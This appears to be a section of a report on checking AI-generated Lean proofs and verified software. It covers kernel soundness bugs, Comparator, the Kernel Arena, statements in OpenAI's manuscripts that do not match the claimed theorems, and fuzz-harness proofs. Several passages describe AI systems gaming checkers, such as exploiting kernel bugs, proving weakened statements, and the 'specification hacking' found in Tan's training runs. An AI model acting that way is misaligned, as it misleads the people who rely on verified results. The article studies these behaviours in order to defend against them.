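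The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without a kernel check, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records the use of this tactic as an extra axiom. Anyone who ran `#print axioms` could see that something was wrong, because the command listed this axiom after the three standard ones.

Checking a proof's axioms doesn't catch the false disproof of Collatz, because exploiting a kernel bug requires no extra axiom. A malicious file can also change what `#print axioms` displays, so the check has to run where the file can't affect it.

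### Comparator

In May 2025, Rute proposed an official tool that would re-check a proof, trace its axioms and compare it with a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator does all three. Lean FRO developed it with feedback from the organizers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions for AI systems, and it now also checks submissions to Lean's public leaderboard, Lean Eval.

According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool checks that every definition used in the trusted statement is the same in the submission, so redefining the plus sign no longer works. It also looks for the required theorem by name, which would have exposed DeepSeek's missing theorems. It reads the axioms from the exported proof, where the submission's code can't interfere.

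The sandbox is there because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs, including one that tampers with the Lean installation. The user must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, because doing so could have altered the trusted file.

The guarantee still depends on the kernel. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, the Collatz bug could get past Comparator. Comparator can run Nanoda as a second checker, so that a false proof has to get past both, but this is optional and the documentation's sample configuration leaves it off. That seems the wrong default for AI-generated proofs.

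Some tasks also ask for an answer as well as a proof, and leave a blank in the trusted file for it. A model asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis" and then prove, trivially, that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this. The documentation therefore requires a further check of any such answer, possibly by a person. (Comparator also has no way to tell whether the trusted statement is the theorem that somebody claims to have proved.)

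Bailey doubted in 2025 that laboratories would use such thorough checks in training, because re-checking everything a proof depends on takes too long. Faster checkers have weakened this objection. Re-checking all of Mathlib for each of a million proofs would take about 23,000 processor-days with the official kernel, but about 730 with the fastest checker available in November 2026. A laboratory could also run the thorough check only on proofs that pass a quick one, since the rest earn no reward.

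### Several kernels and the Arena

A second kernel can catch a bug in the first only if it doesn't share that bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes Nanoda as an independent program with a different approach. Another checker, lean4lean, is written mostly in Lean, but its developers derived it directly from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore warns that it probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs, and it did share the Collatz bug. But in the later case where Nanoda and the official kernel both accepted a false proof, the developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug.

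Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 as a way to find such errors systematically. The arena gives every checker the same valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. On the first day, users discussing the Lean project noticed that Nanoda accepted an invalid kind of declaration.

By late November the Arena had 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, in languages including COBOL, Fortran and TeX. In Lean's results, 15 of them, including the official kernel and Nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine accepted at least one. The others accepted none but declined some tests, crashed or ran out of time.

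A perfect score means only that a checker avoids the mistakes people have thought to test for, so the Arena's maintainers ask for more invalid proofs. One test, `nested-unused-param`, seems to cover the kind of bug behind the Collatz proof, and one checker still accepts it.

### More kernels or a smaller one?

The Lean team has mainly responded by calling for more checkers. Lean's developers (2026) had already argued in a June presentation that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The postmortem draws the same conclusion from the Collatz case, where the false proof needed two separate bugs and an old copy of Nanoda.

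Using more than one checker is a good defence against accidents. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a million, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. That figure doesn't apply to a system that searches for proofs that pass, because it can combine a bug in one checker with a bug in the other, as the Collatz proof did. More checkers make the search harder, but by less than multiplying the error rates suggests.

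Critics elsewhere in the field say Lean's kernel does too much. Paulson titled his post about the episode "Why is it all in the kernel?" He wrote that he was not gloating, because people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a terrible one tomorrow.

HOL Light, one of the systems behind the Kepler proof, has a much smaller kernel than Lean, with about 500 lines compared with about 8,000. The kernel has no built-in rules for trees, lists or recursive functions, so other code has to construct them from simpler logic and prove that they behave correctly. A mistake in that code normally makes a proof fail, whereas a mistake in Lean's kernel can lead Lean to accept a false theorem.

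The bugs of 2026 support the critics on this point. Two of the five soundness bugs in the table involved nested types, and several of the other August changes tightened the same part of the kernel. A system like HOL Light would keep that machinery outside the trusted core.

But Lean can't easily follow the advice. Its kernel evaluates functions as part of checking a proof, and much of Mathlib relies on this. Moving that work out of the kernel would probably require changing a great many existing proofs and make them slower to check. Adding checkers requires no change to the library, and people have already written dozens. The critics have the better argument for a new proof assistant, but the practical choice for Lean is to use several well-tested kernels, provided that people run them and keep them up to date.

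### Checking old proofs again

A soundness bug casts some doubt on every proof that the flawed versions accepted. Brossard lists all Lean 4 releases up to 4.31 as affected by the Collatz bug and advises organizations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with a patched kernel.

This casts very little doubt on most earlier mathematics, because a mathematician writing ordinary Lean would not send a malformed type definition straight to the kernel by accident. Re-checking also takes little effort, and Mathlib has already been re-checked. In the Arena's November round, 25 of the 36 checkers accepted the entire library, including Nanoda and a patched official kernel. Most of the rest could not finish the test or declined it. Two rejected the library, but both had also accepted invalid proofs, and the Arena counts their rejections as errors. Most checkers also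 accepted a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

Proofs written by AI deserve more suspicion, because a system pushed to pass the checker might find a bug that no person would. Anthropic's agents wrote their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for Lean 4.30, one of the affected versions. Nanoda accepted that proof too, and it was later moved to Lean 4.33, which includes the kernel fixes of July and August.

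Proofs that nobody maintains are harder to recheck with a patched version of Lean. The AlphaProof proof that no longer compiles, for example, would need repair first.

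## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: when the checked statement is not the claimed theorem

Even a bug-free kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. This became a practical problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not contain the paper's main theorem.

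### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

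OpenAI was fairly careful about what it claimed for the Lean code. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it offered formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised more later. The repository's notes, quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that some unformalized results "could have issues". Within four days OpenAI had repaired 14 papers and withdrawn three others because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code.

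The published counts of formalized results look inconsistent at first. Kevin Buzzard, on his blog Xena, writes both that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code and that 290 theorems did. Leech and colleagues give 42%. These figures count different things:

| What the count covers | With Lean code | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with some Lean code (45%) | about 325 | 722 |
| Theorems with Lean code | 290 | – |
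| Problems with a complete Lean proof (42%) | about 156 | 372 |

OpenAI published about 1.9 papers per problem, which is consistent with the count of 290 theorems for 156 problems. The extra 35 or so papers probably arise because several papers can share one formalization. OpenAI documents its Lean code by problem, and the group of papers for one problem can span several topics. The Unique Games Conjecture group, for instance, also includes papers on Max-Cut and Vertex Cover, two well-known optimization problems. The number of papers "with Lean code" therefore depends on how one assigns a group's code to its papers.

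### A corollary in place of the theorem

Of the 290 theorems, about 38 (13%) came with code that neither stated nor proved the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete and included whatever it had.

His example is Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. It concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how far a geometric object is from being smooth at a point. Paper 194 claims to prove the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard still considers that corollary an impressive result. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates spaces to algebraic structures, has the same shortcoming.

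Comparator can't detect this, because the trusted statement in OpenAI's Comparator files for paper 194 is itself the corollary. A reader who sees that the paper's Lean code passes could easily conclude that Lean has confirmed Lech's conjecture.

The mismatch can also be in the proof rather than the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and concluded that the two don't correspond. The theorem may still hold, but nobody should cite the Lean code as evidence for the written proof.

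### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes asking four questions before accepting that Lean has checked a theorem, particularly if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Only the first needs a mathematician. Buzzard illustrates it with the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. The repair is to require that a, b and c be positive:

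```
def FermatRepaired : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The more dangerous kind of error makes the theorem easier to prove:

```
def FermatTooEasy : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    ∃ n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists". The repaired statement rules out a solution for every exponent from 3 up. The second statement requires only that, for each choice of a, b and c, the equation fails for at least one such exponent. School algebra is enough to prove this. Suppose that a³ + b³ = c³. Then c is larger than both a and b, so

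$$c^4 = c\,(a^3+b^3) = c\,a^3 + c\,b^3 > a^4 + b^4,$$

and the equation fails for n = 4. Lean would accept the proof without complaint, and a hurried reader would see the right symbols in roughly the right places.

Buzzard told Anthropic that he could make no claims about its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until he had seen the code compile. He ran it in a sandbox because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files.

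Comparator mostly settles whether the code proves the theorem as stated. To guard against kernel bugs, Lean 4.36.0 has the command `lake check --paranoid`, which checks a whole project with Lean's own kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of `False`.

In November, the AI agents that write the website Artificial Wasteland checked 26 of its Lean files against the four questions. The site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that two files had stopped compiling under the newest Lean, but that after some repairs every kernel accepted all 26. Eight theorems that nobody had edited now depended on the axiom of choice, because the new release used a different proof of a minor fact about natural numbers. The most common fault was in the site's English, where 13 sentences claimed more than the files proved. The agents listed 20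 further discrepancies to deal with later. These counts are rough because AI agents did the reading.

### How much code a statement rests on

Reading the formal statement is quick if Mathlib already has the definitions. If it doesn't, the reader must also check whatever definitions the author added:

| Statement | Code outside Mathlib that the statement relies on |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 1 line |
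| Zeros of the zeta function (OpenAI) | 9 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (no proof) | over 10,000 lines |

OpenAI's October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was among the most important results in the release, though a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded it the following month. The proof of the 7/8 result takes 199 pages, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging in that statement.

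The Hodge conjecture is much harder to state in Lean. It concerns which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Mathlib lacks the "cycle class map", which assigns a topological feature to each smaller shape, so a proposed Lean version needed more than 10,000 lines of code before the statement itself. Some of that code may be proofs, which a reader can skip, but the definitions could be wrong in many places.

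Axiom's theorem is harder to assess. According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom stated this using Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from it, and about 5,600 of those contain the definitions that matter. These include the sporadic group definitions, which nobody seems to have checked.

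Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof can expose a wrong definition. If the library defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and no proof could pass. But a proof would not expose a definition that is too loose. If one of the infinite families accidentally included far too many groups, the list would still be complete and the theorem would be easier to prove. The Lean version of the Hodge conjecture can't be tested this way because it has no proof.

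Software can at least find the lines that a person needs to read. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that starts from a theorem's statement and collects the definitions in it, then whatever those use, and so on. It leaves out anything that appears only inside a proof, because the kernel checks proofs and they can't change what a statement means. This cut the items to review from 1,963 to 5 for Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and from 227 to 14 for a theorem about Brownian motion.

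The method saves much less where definitions make up most of the code. In a formalization of a cryptographic signature scheme, the average reduction was only 27%. The tool also assumes Mathlib is correct, and it counts definitions rather than the hours needed to understand them. One definition of a sporadic group may take longer to check than a hundred simple ones.

These results support a point in *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal proof to oversee AI. The essay's author can ignore the individual lines of a generated proof but has to understand the statement, definitions and assumptions. This saves a great deal of reading for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the classification still requires reading thousands of lines.

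### Measuring whether a translation is faithful

OpenAI's 13% figure counts cases where the code's main theorem was a different result from the paper's, so it is not an error rate for AI translation. In the other 252 or so, the code's main theorem is at least meant to be the paper's, but a wrong assumption or definition could still change its meaning. Buzzard expects that most of his tests would turn out well, but as of mid-November nobody had applied them systematically.

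Expert review gives the most direct measurements. Reviewers accepted about 60% of AlphaProof's olympiad translations, but only about 43% of the statements in the audit that Prove2Me's developers cite. The Goedel-Prover team found faults in more than 80% of a sample, but the sample came from unsolved problems, where mistranslations are overrepresented because they often make a problem false and therefore unsolvable. None of these figures describes the much stronger models of late 2026.

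Yanahama and Sannai list the usual translation errors: mismatched definitions, missing or extra assumptions, a different goal, quantifiers in the wrong place, and numbers of the wrong type. They illustrate the last with the equation 3/2 = 1.5. If the translator doesn't specify real numbers, Lean treats 3/2 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down, and the translation can become the true statement 3/2 = 1. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2022), who analysed 150 failed translations and found that mismatched definitions were the most common fault.

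Expert review is slow, so developers also use automatic tests. The simplest checks whether the statement compiles, but every faulty example above would pass. Another compares the wording with a reference translation, which penalizes a correct statement in unfamiliar notation and may miss a single misplaced quantifier.

DeepMind used a more rigorous test to train AlphaProof's translator, in which a prover tries to show that the new statement is equivalent to an expert's version. If the prover fails, the two may still be equivalent, since a proof may exist that it couldn't find.

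A successful proof of equivalence can also mislead, because any two proved theorems are logically equivalent. Given a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean will accept a proof that it holds if and only if 1 + 1 = 2. A strong enough prover could therefore "confirm" a bad translation by proving both statements separately. DeepMind gave the prover little computing power for this task, which makes such accidents less likely. As provers improve, the test becomes less reliable unless developers restrict which methods the prover may use.

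Back-translation into ordinary language, which Prove2Me uses, needs no expert version. It works well for errors that are visible in English, such as "there is an exponent" instead of "for every exponent". It could easily miss Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, because "for all natural numbers a, b and c" sounds right to a mathematician who starts the natural numbers at 1.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no automatic method can be perfect, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no algorithm can always do. Their result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, and most theorems are not written to be ambiguous. The result rules out a translator that is always faithful, but not one that makes fewer mistakes than a careful person.

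### Collections and registries

One remedy is to get the statement right before anyone tries to prove it. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection run by Google DeepMind, contains Lean statements of open problems, generally without proofs. People review each contribution. The collection also accepts "test statements", small facts that should hold if a definition is right, similar to programmers' unit tests. Testing Buzzard's version of Fermat with a = b = c = 0 would have exposed the mistake at once.

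The maintainers also plan to run AlphaProof on the collection from time to time. If it solved a famous open problem within minutes, the most likely explanation would once have been a faulty statement. Such a result is weaker evidence of a fault now that a model can solve real open problems in about three hours, so a person has to look at each case.

Lean's public leaderboard, Lean Eval, is meant for problems that people can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of additional code. This avoids much of the difficulty and keeps the statements readable, but it excludes subjects that Mathlib doesn't yet cover, such as those needed for the Hodge conjecture.

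Theorems that come with a proof need a different arrangement. When the start-up Math Inc. announced its proof of the prime number theorem, Rute (2025) asked in *Checking large AI generated projects* how anyone could know that the statement of a large AI proof was correct. GasStationManager (2026) then proposed a registry in *VibeRegistry / slopnet*, in which software checks the proofs and human experts sign off the statements. The registry had entries for two projects when it was announced in February.

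A larger registry, Palomar, opened in August 2026 with support from Lean FRO. A submission has three main parts: a short, readable file of formal statements, a separate module with the proofs, and a description of the results in ordinary language. Comparator checks the proofs against the statements, and a language model then judges whether the statements appear to match the description (Tao, 2026, *Palomar*). Tao, who sits on the registry's advisory board, stresses that this falls well short of peer review.

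The language model would probably catch a case like Lech's conjecture, where the description would go far beyond the statement, but it is less likely to catch an error inside 5,600 lines of definitions. Palomar also publishes the exact statement, the libraries behind it and the review's comments, so that a specialist can check them later. An entry from 4 December is number 89, which suggests that the registry had been taking in about six results a week, whereas OpenAI released code for 290 theorems in a day.

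Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research papers, shows each original statement beside its Lean version. It warns that the match between the two is experimental and requires human verification.

Some mathematicians think that even a correct match is not enough. Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Friedman would accept a result as known only after studying the argument. That standard is reasonable for understanding a theorem but too strict for deciding whether it is true. If the other three of Buzzard's questions have good answers, deciding that requires reading only the statement and its definitions.

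A mathematician needs to know only a modest amount of Lean for this. Mitchell Taylor, who says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, recalls needing roughly ten hours of classes before he could confidently check that AI had formalized his papers correctly. But he was checking his own theorems and knew exactly what they should mean. OpenAI is the only author named on its manuscripts, so specialists in each field who had no part in writing them have to do the checking. If each statement took two hours, checking all 290 would take about 15 working weeks in total, and longer where the code defines its own terms.

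## Verified software: proofs of programs and the problem of specification

A specialist who checks one of OpenAI's Lean files can compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. Software seldom has such a definite reference, because descriptions of what a program should do are usually spread across its documentation, its tests and its developers' memories. Formal verification means writing a formal description of what the program should do, called a specification, and then proving that the program meets it on every possible input. Lean and Rocq check these proofs with the same kernels they use for mathematics, so software was the obvious next field to try.

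### One function and two specifications

In Lean, a program and the proof about it can share a file. This function returns the larger of two natural numbers:

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_spec (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The specification is the theorem's statement that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. In the proof, `unfold` replaces the function's name with its code, `split` separates the two branches of the `if`, and `omega` proves each branch by arithmetic.

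If the author leaves out the last part and asks only for a result at least as large as both inputs, a function that returns a + b meets the specification. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8, which is wrong, but Lean accepts the proof because 8 is at least as large as both.

### The verifier that software already had

Programmers can also check a program by running it. A test that expects 5 from the inputs 3 and 5 rejects a function that returns a + b, but it passes one that returns 5 whatever the input. A test checks the exact answer for a few inputs, while a proof covers every input but establishes only the properties that somebody stated.

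Tests also give a verifiable reward, and AI laboratories train coding models on whether their programs pass. Software therefore always had an easy automatic check, which mathematics did not have before Lean, but it lacked one that covers every input.

Fuzzing extends testing to huge numbers of random inputs. A fuzzer feeds them to a small program called a harness, which passes them to the library under test, and the fuzzer checks for crashes. Nobody has to supply expected answers, because a crash is always wrong, but many faults don't cause one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

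### The old price

The standard example of fully verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). The kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture also took about 20. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the seL4 proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, the verification would have cost $2 million, or about $230 per line of C.

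CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, took three person-years. Few other projects could justify such sums.

In the late 1970s Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that verifying programs was worthwhile at all. They argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read it, discuss it and reuse it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about code. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, returns to that debate and attributes the new interest in verification mainly to AI coding. Agents write programs that people don't fully understand, and they also make proofs easier to produce. With a proof checker, nobody has to read the proofs, so the old objection no longer applies to them, but somebody still has to read the specification.

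### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest recent project came from Anthropic and the start-up Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Writing 123 specifications by hand would have been a huge task. The team avoided it by reusing the fuzz harnesses that developers already maintain for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure:

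1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash on an illegal memory access instead of silently carrying on.
2. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
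4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The last step is easy to cheat on, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The team penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited all the changes.

For each of 239 harnesses, the theorem is that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB, assuming a single thread and a fixed memory budget (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Some harnesses also check that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and their theorems cover this too. These properties are narrower than the correctness of the library.

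The work took a few weeks and uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, and the whole set came to about 180 million lines.

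This is far faster than seL4, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 theorem describes everything the kernel should do, whereas most of Claude's theorems rule out crashes. Where Claude patched a bug, the proof covers the patched version, so it doesn't help users until the maintainers adopt the patch. Outsiders can re-check only some of the work. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the libraries.

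The proofs are also about RISC-V programs, while most laptops and servers have x86 or Arm processors. A week later, the security company Zellic announced a proof about an entire 64-bit x86 program running on Linux, which it believes is the first such proof published. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

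### What a fuzz harness leaves out

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object to using harnesses as specifications. A harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in one fixed order, and a proof about the harness covers only that order.

They illustrate this with an invented library that opens a piece of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function mistakenly limits each request to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte piece and then requests another 40, it copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof that the harness never crashes is valid even though the library contains the bug.

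The bug is made up, but the gap exists in real libraries. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs and found that the harnesses called 22.1% of a library's functions on average. For pupnp, the figure was 0.8%.

Their remedy is a harness that reads its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read, read, close", and carries out any sequence the library's rules allow. AI agents extract those rules from the code and documentation, and the researchers review them. The new harnesses reach 89.3% of the functions on average. Ordinary testing with them has already found new bugs.

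Proving that such a harness never crashes is much harder. Because the sequence of calls can be any length, the prover has to find an invariant, a fact that stays true after every call. In the example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. Lim and colleagues have published their harnesses as challenges for AI provers but have not proved them crash-free. They make a good case that Anthropic's theorems cover less than the phrase "123 verified libraries" suggests, though ruling out crashes in one common pattern of use is still useful.

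### Three proofs about zlib

AI systems have proved at least three different things about versions of the compression library zlib, which shows how much the meaning of "verified" can vary.

| What the AI verified | Property proved | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| The C library, through its fuzz harness | The harness never crashes on inputs under 64 MB | The 42% of functions that the harness doesn't call |
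| The version inside the Linux kernel | The code follows RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format | Copies of zlib outside the kernel |
| A new version written in Lean | Decompression recovers the original data | The C code, and how small the compressed data is |

The third proof dates from February 2026. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib in Lean, and the new version passed the library's test suite. The AI then proved a theorem that de Moura presented in a talk the following month:

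$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

for every piece of data *d* smaller than 1 GB and every compression level ℓ. No amount of testing could establish this. Taken alone, however, the equation would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same. The tests rule that out.

De Moura concludes that AI capability is no longer the barrier to verified software. This is convincing for zlib, but zlib is an unusually easy case because what users most want from it can be written as a single equation, which is not true of a web browser or a payroll system.

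Other kinds of software come with a ready-made specification too. A simple, slow program can serve as the specification for a fast one that should give the same results. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, then asked an AI for a version that uses memory differently and a proof that the two agree. The AI supplied 70 lines of code and proof. In translation, the original defines what the translated version must mean, so software in Theorem's *lf-lean* generated the correctness conditions for 1,276 translations from Rocq into Lean. Theorem estimates that people would have needed two and a half years for the verification alone.

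### SymCrypt and Signal

Rewriting a library in Lean doesn't verify the original code, which is what people use. Microsoft takes a different approach with SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library. Its engineers write ordinary Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean functions, and the team proves theorems about those functions. Cryptography suits this approach because published standards define what each routine should compute, so the team can aim to verify each routine's full behaviour.

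The engineers keep optimizing the code for new hardware, and the proofs have to be updated to match. In an April 2026 talk, de Moura quoted Son Ho of the SymCrypt team as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it".

The same tools can also be used to prove much weaker claims. The company Runtime Verification used Aeneas on a Rust replacement for some C code in Linux. It proved that every run returns normally, fails in a controlled way or never ends, and that none has undefined behaviour. A program stuck in an infinite loop would satisfy this. The company acknowledges that safe Rust already guarantees much of it.

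Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced a more ambitious project, Signal Shot, on 21 April 2026. It aims to verify both the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. These are separate tasks, because the code could contain a mistake even if the protocol were secure, or could faithfully follow a flawed protocol. The announcement described the goal and the tools, including Aeneas and Mathlib, but did not present a theorem.

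Announcements of verified software can easily leave the wrong impression. In October 2025, Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* reported a project with the security firm Nethermind to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The two firms verified these chips, which are components of the system, in Lean against an official description of RISC-V. In May 2026, after a bug was found in SP1 Hypercube, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

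### What carries over from mathematics

Lean's kernel and tactics such as `omega` work unchanged for proofs about programs, and the AI provers carry over nearly as well. As late as September 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert as "project manager". In July 2025, the blockchain company Category Labs spent four person-weeks on a manual proof that every transaction its network accepts can pay its fees. The company writes in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that it would not now be surprised if agents did more than 95% of such a proof.

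Kleppmann (2025) had already called writing proofs one of the best uses of language models in *Prediction*, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs unless the checker itself has a soundness bug.

Software specifications can't be reused the way mathematical definitions can. Mathematicians share their definitions, so one formal definition of a prime number serves thousands of theorems, but a company's payroll rules serve only one payroll system. For something like a queue that several processes use at once, Tolmach and Klaus list the choices that must be made before any proof: whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations another process can interrupt.

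Programs, unlike theorems, also change after they are proved correct, so each new release may need a new proof. Even unchanged source code can need one when it runs on a different processor. One example is the proof that seL4 enforces integrity, which means that an attack on an untrusted part of a system can't compromise the critical parts. Researchers first proved this for 32-bit Arm chips and, as *Proof that seL4 enforces integrity established for RISC-V* reports, later had to prove it again for RISC-V.

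Finally, a claim about compiled code needs a formal model of the processor, the operating system and any library the program calls, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers. If the model differs from the real machine, the proof may not apply. Anthropic's formal models leave out multithreading, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware.

The model of the program can also be wrong. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude describe one of Anthropic's software packages in Lean and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus praise the result, but point out that Claude's Lean version is only an interpretation of the original. It could omit an error path, and no proof would reveal the omission. A tool like Aeneas translates by fixed rules, so correcting a mistake in a rule fixes every translation that used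 it.

### Training on verified code

A proof checker can reward verified programs as well as proofs, but a weak specification does more damage with programs. When AlphaProof trained on a mistranslated theorem, it still had to prove the statement it was given. In verified programming, the model usually writes both the program and the proof, so if the specification allows several programs, training favours whichever is easiest to verify. For example, a model asked for the larger of two natural numbers could learn to add them if the specification only requires a result at least as large as each.

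In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tan (2026) trained open models in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications beside the code and an automatic solver does most of the proving. The tasks came from a collection of programming problems, and the reward depended on whether the program compiled and the verifier accepted it. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but inspection showed that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems, a behaviour Tan calls specification hacking.

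Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and let the models see the verifier's messages and try again. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The problem with the first result could not be seen from the verifier's score alone. The two results come from different tasks and training methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much of the first gain was false.

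Tan also built an agent that splits Lean verification tasks into subgoals and repairs failed proofs. Without further training of the model, the agent raised the pass rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2% and solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks in the VERINA benchmark. Tan's Dalek-Bench is closer to real work. It draws on a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, and each task sits inside a large body of existing code. Early results on Dalek-Bench were weak.

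The models had little verified code to learn from. According to Tan, the amount that exists is orders of magnitude smaller than the libraries of mathematical proofs.

### Can AI write the specifications?

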